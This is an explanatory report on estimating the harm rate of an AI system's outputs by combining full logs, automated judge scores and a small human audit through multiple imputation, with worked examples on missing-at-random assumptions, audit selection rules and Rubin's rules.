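# Estimating AI harm rates from unlabelled logs and a small human audit with multiple imputation

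## The problem: millions of logged outputs and a few thousand human labels

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs, over some period, that a human reviewer judging correctly would label harmful. Nobody can measure it by reading every output. ChatGPT users alone were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025), while a team of reviewers might read a few thousand outputs.

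Multiple imputation is one way to estimate a rate from records as incomplete as these. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced it in the 1970s. The analyst fits a model to the complete records, uses it to fill in each missing value several times by random draws, analyses each filled-in dataset separately, and combines the results. Because the draws differ, the spread between the filled-in datasets shows how much uncertainty comes from the missing values. Epidemiologists use the method routinely, sometimes to join a small health survey to a register of a whole population, which is much like an AI company's problem of joining a small audit to a huge log.

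However, no published study seems to have run the full register-and-survey procedure on an AI system's logs. The case for using it rests on results from health data, experiments that test parts of the procedure on AI outputs, and calculations.

### The harm rate and the data that bear on it

The log is the full record of a system's outputs in a period. Number the outputs from 1 to N, and let yᵢ be 1 if a correct human review would call output i harmful and 0 if it would not. The harm rate is then

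θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

This rate describes one log. If people labelled every output in it correctly, there would be nothing left to estimate, but next month's log could still have a different rate.

The definition of harm and the unit of counting both have to stay fixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures describe users' distress, but changing the denominator can also move a rate of harmful outputs sevenfold. In this report, the unit is always the single output.

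Three kinds of data can help estimate θ. The first is variables that the company's systems already record for every output. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, had the country of the user's account, the subscription plan and an age band. The second is judge scores. A judge is an automated model that scores or flags outputs for harm, and a company can run one on the whole log if it pays for the computing. The third is human labels, which exist only for the audited sample.

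The human label defines the target, and the judge's score is evidence about it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) allows that automated ratings might replace human ones where little is at stake and the thing measured is well defined. For safety assessment, however, it keeps expert ratings as the standard for checking automated ones.

### A population register and a health survey

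Finland keeps registers covering its whole population, with each person's age, sex, education, place of residence, hospital stays and death. The registers contain nothing about cholesterol or smoking, so researchers have to collect that data through expensive surveys.

Härkänen, Kulathinal and Vijayakumar (2024), in *Efficiency gain in association studies based on population surveys*, started with 7,938 people selected for the Health 2000 survey who had no ischaemic heart disease at the outset, and added 484,483 people drawn at random from the register. No one had examined or questioned the added people, so each survey variable was missing for between 98.5% and 99% of the combined sample. Multiple imputation filled in the missing cholesterol readings and smoking habits using the register data available for everyone.

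The log corresponds to the register, the audit to the survey, and a human label to a cholesterol reading. The judge's score corresponds to a register entry that is closely tied to the survey answer, as a hospital stay for alcohol poisoning is tied to how much someone drinks. *Comparing weighting and imputation methods for enhancing statistical inference of health surveys* (2023) describes the aim of such an exercise for healthcare organisations as a "hypothetical survey of the entire sampling frame that had 100% response". For an AI company, the equivalent would be a hypothetical audit of every output in the log.

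The study by Härkänen and colleagues differs from a harm audit in one respect. They wanted to know how risk factors relate to heart disease, and the registers already recorded who had fallen ill. In a harm audit, the missing variable is the one to be averaged. *Adjustment for survey non-participation using record linkage and multiple imputation* (Mcminn, Martikainen and colleagues, 2021) is a closer match because it estimates average alcohol consumption, which only the questionnaire could measure.

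The reason a value is missing also matters. In the Finnish work, survey answers for the added register sample were missing completely at random (MCAR), because a random draw decided whose answers were absent, regardless of anything about the person. Härkänen and colleagues thought that answers missing through nonresponse within the survey itself were very likely missing not at random (MNAR). Even among people who were alike on the recorded variables, those who didn't respond probably differed in the things the survey asked about. An audit can have both kinds of missing values. Most outputs lack a label because nobody selected them, but a few were selected and then something went wrong with the labelling, and those few can distort the estimated harm rate out of proportion to their number.

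### Outputs without a review, and reviews without an answer

Survey statisticians distinguish two ways a selected case can fail to yield data. In one, unit nonresponse, the case yields no data at all. Of the 7,167 people in the invited sample that Mcminn and colleagues studied, 1,040 did not return the questionnaire. Of these nonrespondents, 6.2% were later hospitalised or died because of alcohol, compared with 3.4% of those who took part.

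Unit nonresponse in an audit occurs when auditors select an output but nobody reviews it. The most common reason may be that the text has been deleted or that reviewers aren't allowed to read it. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days of a user deleting it. If the company's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A company could therefore have a judge's score for an output that nobody can read any more. Imputation can at least address this gap, because the score is still available.

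Imputation can fill in labels only for outputs that have a record, so the resulting estimate describes only the traffic in the log. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that had been deactivated or banned. If banned accounts drew more harmful outputs than others did, which seems likely, the remaining traffic will have a lower harm rate than the traffic as a whole.

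Item nonresponse is the milder failure, in which a reviewer reads the output but leaves one or more labels blank. It can arise when reviewers are unsure. For example, in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), people rated chatbot conversations for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and other faults, and could answer "No", "Yes" or "Unsure". An auditor who gets an "Unsure" can treat the label as missing and impute it, count it as harmless, or send the output to a second reviewer. Counting it as harmless lowers the estimated harm rate. Imputing it from the confident answers assumes that borderline outputs are harmful about as often as clear-cut ones with the same recorded variables and judge score, and it's not obvious why they would be.

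### What a real log looks like

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most detailed public account of harm rates in a deployed system's log. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models in the series. They included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They state that their figures best represent this filtered slice.

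Every label came from a judge. For each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model read a conversation and decided whether the final assistant turn was a case of it. For GPT-5.4 in production this gave, per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Category | Flagged turns per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 |
| Hate | 39.0 |
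| Self-harm | 3.7 |

At these rates, a purely random human audit is nearly useless for the rarer categories. An audit of 3,000 turns would find about ten fabricated facts on average, and only about one in nine such audits would find a self-harm violation. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), even the company's automated method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

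Williams and colleagues caution that all their rates are outputs of fixed measurement procedures, which "have been validated but may be imperfect". Even small errors matter when the rates are this low. A grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless turn in every 10,000 would add about 10 per 100,000 to a category's rate, nearly three times the whole figure for self-harm. False alarms can also distort comparisons between models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier Sol model, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra's true rate of such behaviour may not be half of Sol's, since both totals include false alarms.

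The researchers used the 1.3 million conversations to forecast a model's rates in production before its release, by replaying old conversations with the new model and using the grader's counts as predictions. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before (on the categories that both covered). Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would persist, and its worst prediction was off by a factor of 21.

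The production figures are more useful than the forecasts for estimating a harm rate. They supply the first two kinds of data, recorded variables and judge scores, on a large scale. They also show why an estimate should state the period it covers, because rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison. Estimating the rate of harmful turns, rather than flagged ones, would also require human labels from the same log.

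### A running example

Suppose a company has a log of 1,000,000 outputs, and a judge flags 20,000 of them. The company doesn't know it, but 30% of the flagged outputs and 0.1% of the rest are harmful. Auditors draw 1,000 outputs at random from each group and label them.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Truly harmful | 6,000 (30%) | 980 (0.1%) | 6,980 (0.698%) |
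| Audited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Found harmful | 300 | 1 | 301 (15%) |

Of the audited outputs, 15% were harmful, more than twenty times the true harm rate of 0.698%. The audited share is so high because half of the audit came from the 2% of the log that contained most of the harm, not because of labelling errors. Counting the judge's flags gives 2%, which is closer but still nearly three times the true rate.

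Imputation treats the two groups separately. At the audited rate of 30%, 5,700 of the 19,000 unlabelled outputs that the judge flagged would be harmful. Among the 979,000 unlabelled outputs that the judge passed, the audited rate is 0.1%, which adds 979. With the 301 that the auditors found, the estimate is 6,980 harmful outputs, or 0.698% of the total. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the audited rates match the true rates exactly.) Multiple imputation would draw the missing labels at random with these probabilities many times, which gives an interval as well as a single estimate.

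### Five premises

The argument for trusting such an estimate and its interval needs five premises.

1. The labels are missing at random (MAR): among outputs alike on the recorded variables and judge score, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be labelled.
2. There is overlap: every kind of output in the log had some chance of being audited.
3. The imputation model is right about how likely each kind of unlabelled output is to be harmful.
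4. The human labels are right.
5. The interval carries the model's uncertainty, so that the random draws reflect doubt about the estimated rates as well as chance in the individual labels.

In the running example, MAR and overlap hold by design because the auditors drew a random sample from each group. MAR would fail if they sought out the worst flagged outputs to label. Overlap failed completely in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which protected privacy by letting no person read a logged message, so no output in its log had any chance of a human label. The paper instead checked its classifiers against human judgements of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another chatbot.

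The example uses a simple imputation model with one harm rate for each group. This is adequate for estimating the overall rate because the audited outputs were drawn at random within each group. If auditors had labelled a larger share of English outputs than of others, and harm varied by language, the same model would give a wrong estimate. The example also assumes that the human labels are correct. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental-health situations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

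The estimate for the 980,000 unflagged outputs depends on a single harmful output found in the audit. The estimated overall harm rate would have been 0.600% if the auditors had found none and 0.796% if they had found two. An interval that treated 0.1% and 30% as known rates would account only for chance in the imputed labels, and would extend about 0.014 percentage points either side of 0.698%.

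## What "missing at random" means when only some outputs are labelled

Two of the five premises, MAR and overlap, concern how outputs are chosen for the audit. A company that runs its own audit can make both true by choosing outputs in the right way, which is unusual for a statistical assumption. But many natural ways to choose outputs, such as reading the worst-looking ones first, can break either premise without the company noticing.

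### The definitions

Let Y be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, as before. Let X be the recorded variables the analyst uses, such as the judge's score and the language. Let R be 1 if the output has a human label and 0 if not. The definitions all concern P(R = 1 | X, Y), the chance that an output has a label given its recorded variables and whether it is harmful.

- MCAR: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). Every output has the same chance of a label.
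- MAR: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance may vary with the recorded variables but not, once they are fixed, with harm.
- MNAR: P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y once X is given.
- Overlap: P(R = 1 | X = x) is above zero for every x that occurs in the log.

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) uses the example of a school that knows every pupil's age and gender but relies on pupils to report their weight. If some pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the obesity data are missing completely at random (MCAR). If older teenagers refuse to answer out of rebelliousness, the data are missing at random (MAR) given age. If obese pupils refuse because they are embarrassed, the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Mohan and Pearl add that several statisticians consider "missing at random" a misnomer. The term is misleading because MAR doesn't require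 a random draw. An audit can sample some kinds of output far more often than others and still satisfy it.

The idea of data being missing at random (MAR) comes from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst can ignore the process that made values go missing. In Bayesian analysis, on which multiple imputation draws, the analyst can ignore that process if the data are MAR and the parameters of the process are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. These are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct inferences.

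Rubin's definition of missing at random (MAR) covered only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) reviewed the literature in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* and found that most later authors required the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. This difference once led two statisticians to disagree in print about whether a dataset with nothing missing was MAR. The stricter version is more useful for an audit because it describes the procedure for choosing outputs, not just which outputs were chosen in one month.

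### Why audited outputs can stand for unaudited ones

MAR matters because it makes the harm rate among audited outputs equal to the harm rate among unaudited outputs with the same X. The proof takes three lines:

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) × P(Y = 1 | X) / P(R = 1 | X), by Bayes' rule

= P(R = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X) / P(R = 1 | X), by MAR

= P(Y = 1 | X).

The same steps with R = 0 give the same answer for the unaudited outputs. The proof requires overlap because it divides by P(R = 1 | X). If that probability is zero for some kind of output, the audit contains no outputs of that kind to learn from.

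The harm rate of the whole log is then an average of the audited rates, weighted by how common each value of X is in the log:

θ = Σ P(X = x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1).

In the running example, where X is the judge's flag, this gives the same 0.698% as before.

Whether MAR holds depends on which variables are in X. In the running example, the auditors labelled 301 of the 6,980 harmful outputs but only 1,699 of the 993,020 harmless ones. Harmful outputs were about 25 times more likely to be audited because the auditors sampled 5% of the flagged outputs and only 0.1% of the rest. Within each group, harmful and harmless outputs were equally likely to be audited. The labels are therefore MAR if X includes the flag and MNAR if it doesn't.

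Adding variables can sometimes make MAR more believable. *Concepts in incomplete data*, part of Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation, has an example in which heavier children refuse to be weighed but don't mind having their waists measured. Waist size predicts weight, so MAR is more believable once the analyst includes it. The judge's score can help in the same way in an audit, but only to the extent that it captures whatever made auditors pick one output over another.

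### Why the labels cannot confirm MAR

In the running example, the judge did not flag 980,000 outputs. For these, the company's records contain one harmful label, 999 harmless labels and 979,000 blanks. If the labels are MAR, about 979 of the blanks are harmful. But the company could have exactly the same records if the auditors had avoided harmful outputs, labelling them only a fifth as often as harmless ones. In that case, about 4,900 of the blanks would be harmful, and the harm rate of the whole log would be 1.09% instead of 0.698%.

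Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any MNAR model an analyst fits to incomplete data, there is an MAR model that fits the observed values exactly as well but makes different predictions about the missing ones. An analyst can test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the result is meaningful only if that model has the right form, and the data can't show whether it does.

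Mohan and Pearl found that data can sometimes contradict MAR if two or more variables have missing values, but not if only one does. For example, suppose reviewers label each output separately for hate and for harassment. If they leave the harassment label blank more often on outputs they have marked as hateful than on other outputs with the same recorded variables, MAR as Mohan and Pearl define it is false. If the data don't show this pattern, MAR could still be false.

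Doing without any assumption isn't practical either. The 2,000 labels in the running example only narrow the harm rate to between 0.03% and 99.83%, depending on whether none or all of the unlabelled outputs are harmful. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) calculated best and worst cases of this kind for classifiers whose test sets lacked 10% to 30% of their labels. They found even those ranges too wide to be useful, so they used multiple imputation. The running example lacks a much larger share of its labels, 99.8%.

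Researchers disagree about how readily to assume MAR. *Concepts in incomplete data* describes it as often sensible and a natural starting point. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that MAR is rarely credible when researchers have merely observed a population, and that an ideal randomised experiment may be the only case where scientists agree that it is. The second view is probably safer for an audit, and adopting it adds little difficulty because the company can choose at random which outputs to label.

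### Carlson and Dell's version for text

Economists who use AI to extract facts from large collections of text have much the same problem as an AI company estimating harm rates from its logs. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, treat it as a missing-data problem. In one of their examples, the goal is to estimate the share of newspaper articles that discuss uncertainty about economic policy. The variable of interest is the careful human label, which is missing for nearly every article, and the AI's output is a prediction of that label.

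Their framework separates the text from X, a short list of variables that determine each article's chance of a human check. The AI can use the whole text to make its prediction, but the choice of articles to check must depend only on X and chance. This MAR assumption is stricter than the one above because, among articles with the same X, selection must be unrelated to the text as well as to the label. They also assume that the chance of selection is known for every value of X and never falls below some fixed positive number, which is a strong form of overlap.

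The aim is to avoid assumptions about the AI judge's mistakes. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) points out that these mistakes can vary with the input and the prompt in ways people predict poorly. A company understands how it picks outputs for review far better than it understands how its judge makes mistakes.

### Which selection rules satisfy MAR and overlap

The table applies the definitions to some ways a company might choose which outputs to audit, assuming that every chosen output gets a label.

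| Outputs chosen for audit | Variables in X | MAR given X? | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple random draw | None needed | Yes (MCAR) | Yes |
| A random draw within each band of judge scores | Score band | Yes | Yes, if every band gets some draws |
| The top 1,000 by judge score | Judge score | Yes | No |
| All outputs that users reported, plus a random draw from the rest | Whether a user reported it | Yes | Yes |
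| The same, but with no record of the reports | Other variables only | No | Yes |
| Only outputs that users reported | Whether a user reported it | Yes | No |
| Only outputs on which two judges disagree | Both verdicts | Yes | No |
| The same, but with the second verdict discarded | First verdict only | No | Yes |

MAR holds whenever the company picks outputs to label using only variables in X, even if the selection is partly random. *Marformer* (2026) makes the same point about systems that decide which missing values to collect next. Such a system has no access to the values it hasn't collected, so its choices can't depend on them, and the resulting data are always MAR.

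That is why the top 1,000 outputs by judge score count as MAR. They are still a bad sample for estimating the harm rate, because the other 999,000 outputs had no chance of being labelled. An imputation model will still produce a figure for them by extending the pattern it finds among the highest scores. Carlson and Dell say social scientists often make this mistake with keywords, checking only the articles that contain certain terms and then drawing conclusions about all articles. Overlap also fails if the company audits only March's outputs and uses the labels to estimate April's harm rate. No April output had any chance of being audited, so the estimate depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes in both months.

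The estimate can depend heavily on whether the log records which outputs users reported. Suppose that, among the 980,000 outputs the judge did not flag, users report 10% of the harmful ones and 0.01% of the harmless ones, which is about 98 of each. Auditors label all 196 reported outputs and 1,000 drawn at random from the rest. About 99 of their 1,196 labels will be harmful, or 8.3%. If the log records which outputs were reported, the analyst can estimate harm separately for reported and unreported outputs and will get about the right answer, 980 harmful outputs. If the reports came in by email and nobody linked them to the log, the analyst may apply the 8.3% to all 980,000 outputs and get about 81,000.

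Disagreement between judges helps show where labels are most needed. Dell and Rambachan recommend checking more of the cases that are hard for the AI to classify, and list disagreement between models as one sign of difficulty. But the auditors should also draw some outputs on which the judges agree, because an audit limited to disagreements would miss every harmful output that both judges had passed. Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that leading AI models tend to make mistakes on the same items, and that this tendency is stronger among more capable models.

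The last two rows of the table show that leaving a variable out of X can restore overlap but violate MAR. With both verdicts in X, outputs on which the judges agree have no chance of a label. With only the first judge's verdict in X, both flagged and unflagged outputs have some chance, so overlap holds. But the labelled outputs in each group are the ones on which the second judge disagreed, and among unflagged outputs those are probably harmful more often than the others. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes the same trade-off in studies of cause and effect, where adding variables makes the counterpart of MAR more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy.

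### When auditors choose by reading the transcript

Suppose an auditor reads the transcripts in the log and labels the outputs that look worst. The labels might seem to be missing at random (MAR), because the auditor used only recorded data to choose which outputs to label.

Formally, the labels are missing at random. Let T be the full text of the transcript. The auditor's choice depends on T and perhaps on mood or chance, so P(R = 1 | T, Y) = P(R = 1 | T).

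This is true, but it rules out almost no way of choosing which outputs to label. For most kinds of harm, a careful reviewer can tell from the transcript whether the output is harmful, so T nearly determines Y. Once T is fixed, Y hardly varies, so the auditor's choice can hardly depend on it. The equation would hold even if the auditor labelled every harmful output and skipped every harmless one, so that every label was "harmful".

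In that extreme case overlap fails completely for the harmless transcripts, because none of them had any chance of being labelled. Less extreme versions have a similar problem. Under MAR given T, the analyst can infer an unaudited output's label from audited outputs with the same text, but long transcripts are almost never identical. Carlson and Dell discuss a reviewer who reads a text, finds it difficult and is then less likely to label it. They write that the analyst could try to correct for this by conditioning on the full text, but that text has so many dimensions that overlap could fail badly.

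Suppose every output's chance of selection, given all its recorded features, stays at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1, a condition called strict overlap. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this limits how much the selected and unselected groups can differ in their average features, and that the limit tightens as the number of features grows. With very many features, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the difference in means, averaged across all the features, has to be close to zero. An auditor who looks for bad outputs is trying to make the two groups differ, so this kind of selection may violate strict overlap when many features are recorded.

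In practice the analyst usually gives the imputation model a summary of the transcript, such as the judge's score, the language and the length. The labels must then be MAR given that summary. They aren't if auditors read the outputs before choosing which to label, because of two outputs with the same score, they label the one that looks worse. If 30% of flagged outputs were harmful and auditors labelled the harmful ones at twice the rate of the harmless ones, 46% of the labelled flagged outputs would be harmful, and the model would apply that 46% to the unlabelled ones.

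If the imputation model were a language model that read the whole transcript and could correctly tell harmful outputs from harmless ones throughout the log, it wouldn't matter how the auditors had chosen which outputs to label. But the estimate would depend on the model being accurate on outputs unlike those the auditors labelled, and labels chosen in this way are poor evidence of that. Dell and Rambachan note that neural networks tend to get worse as the data move away from what they were trained on. Carlson and Dell think even a very capable model wouldn't remove the need for human checks, because greater accuracy can't ensure that the researcher has defined the task clearly enough.

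A better way to use the text is to turn it into a few variables for every output in the log before anyone chooses what to audit. Carlson and Dell suggest a language model's stated confidence in its answer, or a numerical measure of how close each text is in meaning to a description of the target. Auditors can then sample more heavily from the outputs that look suspicious on these variables, while giving every output some chance of selection. An auditor's own first impression can't be used this way, because it exists only for the outputs that the auditor has read.

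### What a random audit guarantees

If the company draws outputs at random, with known probabilities that depend only on X and are never zero, MAR and overlap both hold for the selection. Carlson and Dell's estimator uses the audited sample to correct the AI judge's average error, so the estimate is valid in large samples even if the judge is inaccurate, though it is less precise.

They tried this on 4,157 articles drawn at random from historical American newspapers, all labelled by humans for whether they discussed politics. They used half of the articles to train a classifier. On the other 2,078, they estimated the share about politics using only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the human labels. They did this with a keyword classifier that was right about 77% of the time and a neural network that was right about 92% of the time. With either one, the estimates stayed close to the figure from the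 full set of labels. The intervals were wider when there were fewer labels, especially with the keyword classifier.

This is encouraging, but they chose politics partly because it is a common subject. A 5% sample here is about 104 articles, which would probably include no cases of something that occurs once in 1,000. The protection against a poor predictor also comes from their specific estimator. With multiple imputation, a random draw ensures MAR and overlap, but the imputation model must still be right about how often each kind of output is harmful.

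Nor does a random draw ensure that every selected output gets a label. The chance of a label is the product of two chances:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(selected | X) × P(label returned | selected, X, Y).

The company controls only the chance that an output is selected. The chance that its label comes back can depend on Y if reviewers skip distressing or ambiguous outputs, or if users are quicker to delete conversations that went badly. Slow labels have the same effect. Dervovic and Cashmore give the example of a fraud detector that receives some correct answers later than others. In an audit, the last labels to arrive may well be the disputed ones, because those could go to a second reviewer or a lawyer. An estimate made at the end of the month would treat these late labels as missing.

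A few missing labels can change the estimate a great deal. If the reviewer in the running example had not labelled the one harmful output among the selected unflagged ones, the estimate would have dropped to 0.600%, even though 1,999 of the 2,000 selected outputs had labels.

Carlson and Dell advise using a fixed rule to remove unreadable texts from the whole collection, rather than skipping only the ones that turn up in the sample. In an audit, that would keep the sample and the log comparable, but the estimated harm rate would cover only readable outputs. It doesn't help with outputs that reviewers could read but chose not to label. For those, the analyst has to assume MAR, get someone else to label them, or use delta adjustment, which means shifting their imputed odds of harm by a chosen amount to see how far the estimate moves.

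## How multiple imputation turns audited labels into a harm rate

To estimate the whole log's harm rate from audited labels, a company needs a model of which unlabelled outputs are harmful, even if it audited a random sample.

### The procedure

Let φ be the parameters of the imputation model. These could be one harm rate for each group of outputs, or the coefficients of a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) on the judge's score, the language and the length. The analyst takes six steps.

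1. Fit the model to the audited sample. This gives a posterior distribution for φ, which describes how plausible each value of φ is in light of the labels.
2. Draw one value of φ from the posterior.
3. For each unaudited output, calculate the probability of harm under that value of φ, and draw a label with that probability. Audited outputs keep their human labels.
4. Compute the harm rate of the completed log.
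5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are m completed logs.
6. Combine the m harm rates.

Yang and Kim (2015), in *Fractional Imputation in Survey Sampling*, write the distribution that steps 2 and 3 draw from as an average of the model's predictions over the posterior:

P(missing labels | audit) = ∫ P(missing labels | X, φ) p(φ | audit) dφ.

The last step uses Rubin's rules. Let θ̂ₖ be the harm rate in the k-th completed log. Let Wₖ be the squared standard error that an analyst would report for it if every label in that log were real, which is θ̂ₖ(1 − θ̂ₖ)/N for a log of N outputs. Then:

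- the estimate is the mean, θ̄ = (θ̂₁ + … + θ̂ₘ)/m
- the within variance is W = (W₁ + … + Wₘ)/m
- the between variance is B = Σ(θ̂ₖ − θ̄)²/(m − 1)
- the total variance is T = W + (1 + 1/m)B.

The standard error is the square root of T. B is the part of T that comes from the missing labels, and the extra B/m accounts for using only m imputations.

Strictly, W should be left out, because it treats the log as a sample from an endless stream of outputs, while the harm rate here describes one particular log. For data that cover a whole population, Vink and van Buuren (2014), in *Pooling multiple imputations when the sample happens to be the population*, drop W and use T = B + B/m. They tested both versions on an artificial population of 1,000. With 10% of the values missing, the usual 95% intervals were about twice as wide as necessary and contained the true mean practically every time. With 90%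 or more missing, the two versions gave nearly identical intervals. A small audit also leaves 90% or more of the labels missing, so keeping W barely changes the intervals, and W is useful for calculating how much information is missing.

### The running example

The model in the running example has two parameters, the harm rates among flagged and unflagged outputs. Auditors found 300 harmful outputs among 1,000 flagged and one among 1,000 unflagged. If the analyst adds no prior information, the posteriors are Beta(300, 700) and Beta(1, 999). These are distributions over rates between 0 and 1, with means of 30% and 0.1%.

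Three imputations might look like this, leaving out chance in the individual labels:

| Drawn rate, flagged | Drawn rate, unflagged | Harmful outputs in completed log | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 0.04% | 6,564 | 0.656% |
| 28.7% | 0.22% | 7,908 | 0.791% |
| 30.2% | 0.09% | 6,920 | 0.692% |

Over many imputations the mean settles at 0.698%, with a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points. Most of that comes from one source:

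| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harm rate among unflagged outputs | 0.098 |
| Harm rate among flagged outputs | 0.028 |
| Chance in the individual imputed labels | 0.007 |
| Within-imputation part (W) | 0.008 |
| Total (the squares add up) | 0.102 |

A symmetric 95% interval would run from about 0.50% to 0.90%, although exact methods for rare events are better suited to a group with one harmful label. The common Beta(1, 1) prior, which adds one imaginary harmful label and one imaginary harmless label to each group, would raise the estimate to 0.796%.

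### A larger log hardly helps

The fraction of missing information is the share of the total variance that comes from the missing labels, (1 + 1/m)B/T. In the running example it is 99.3%.

The share of information that is missing is usually smaller than the share of values that are missing, and sometimes much smaller. In *How many imputations do you need?*, von Hippel (2016) estimates the average body mass index of a cohort of American schoolchildren in one round of a survey. That round measured children in only a random 30% of the schools, and 76% of the measurements were missing. But measurements of the same children in other rounds predicted the missing ones very well. Imputation cut the standard error from 0.037 to about 0.022, and only about a third of the information was missing.

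The judge's flag helps less than that. If auditors had ignored it and drawn 2,000 outputs at random from the whole log, the standard error would have been about 0.19 points and the missing information 99.8%. Using the flag both to choose outputs and to impute labels more than triples the information in the audit, but from a starting point of only 0.2%.

A larger log barely narrows the interval. If the log had 100 million outputs instead of one million, with the same proportions and the same audit, the standard error would still be 0.102 points. Labelling another 3,000 unflagged outputs would reduce it to about 0.057 points, if they were harmful at the same rate as those already audited.

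### How many imputations

Rubin originally advised that two to ten imputations are enough, which is about right for the estimate itself. By his formula, the estimate's variance with ten imputations is only about 10% larger than with infinitely many, even when nearly all the information is missing.

The standard error is much less stable. With five imputations, the analyst estimates B from only five numbers, and in the running example the reported standard error would typically be off by about 35%. Repeating the procedure on the same audit could give a noticeably different interval. Von Hippel also worries that researchers could keep imputing until they get a result they like, and a company reporting its own harm rate might be tempted to do the same.

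His rule for the number of imputations is

m = 1 + ½(γ/CV)²,

where γ is the fraction of missing information and CV is how much the standard error may vary between runs, as a share of its size. For a standard error stable to 5%, the running example needs 198 imputations. An older rule, m = 100γ, would give 99.

Since γ is usually unknown beforehand, he recommends estimating it with a pilot run, then using the upper end of the pilot's interval for γ to set the number of imputations in the final run. Small pilots give erratic recommendations. In 100 repetitions on the schoolchildren's data with five pilot imputations each, the recommended number ranged from 4 to 266. A company auditing a log can skip the pilot and use 201 imputations. Because γ can't exceed 1, that is always enough for 5% stability under this rule, and with so few labels the company will need nearly that many anyway.

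The imputation takes little computing. Two hundred imputations of the running example require about 200 million random draws. With only two groups, the analyst can draw the number of harmful outputs in each group directly instead of drawing each label.

### Why the parameters must be redrawn

Skipping step 2 and drawing every set of labels from fixed rates of 30% and 0.1% would give the same estimate, but the spread between the completed logs would fall to about 0.007 points, about a fourteenth of what it should be. An interval that narrow would contain the true rate in only about one audit in seven. This is because, in most audits of this size, the auditors would find either no harmful outputs or at least two among the 1,000 unflagged ones, and the estimate would be off by much more than the interval allows.

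Rubin called imputations "proper" if they adequately reflect the uncertainty in the data, including uncertainty about the model's parameters. *Avoiding bias due to perfect prediction in multiple imputation* (White, Daniel and Royston, 2010) describes three ways to include parameter uncertainty. The analyst can draw each group's rate from a Beta posterior, as in the running example. They can also refit the model for each imputation to a new bootstrap sample, made by picking audited outputs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original audit. Or they can draw the model's coefficients from a normal distribution centred on their estimates, as much of the standard software does.

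An AI judge that gives a probability of harm for each output doesn't redraw anything by itself. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested imputation by language models on opinion surveys. They took samples of 500 respondents, deleted half the answers to a question, imputed them, and estimated how the answers related to political ideology. They asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b once per missing value for a probability distribution over the possible answers, and drew all five imputations from that distribution. The table shows how often the resulting 95% intervals contained the right value across 140 questions.

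| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multiple imputation, parameters redrawn | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown 100 similar respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |

These results don't show that fixed probabilities were the cause. When Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test 100 times on two questions with another model, the intervals were wide enough for the variation in the estimates, but they missed the true value too often because the estimates were biased. Skipping the redraw makes the standard error of a simple average only about 13% too small when half the values are missing completely at random (MCAR), though the error grows as the share of missing labels rises.

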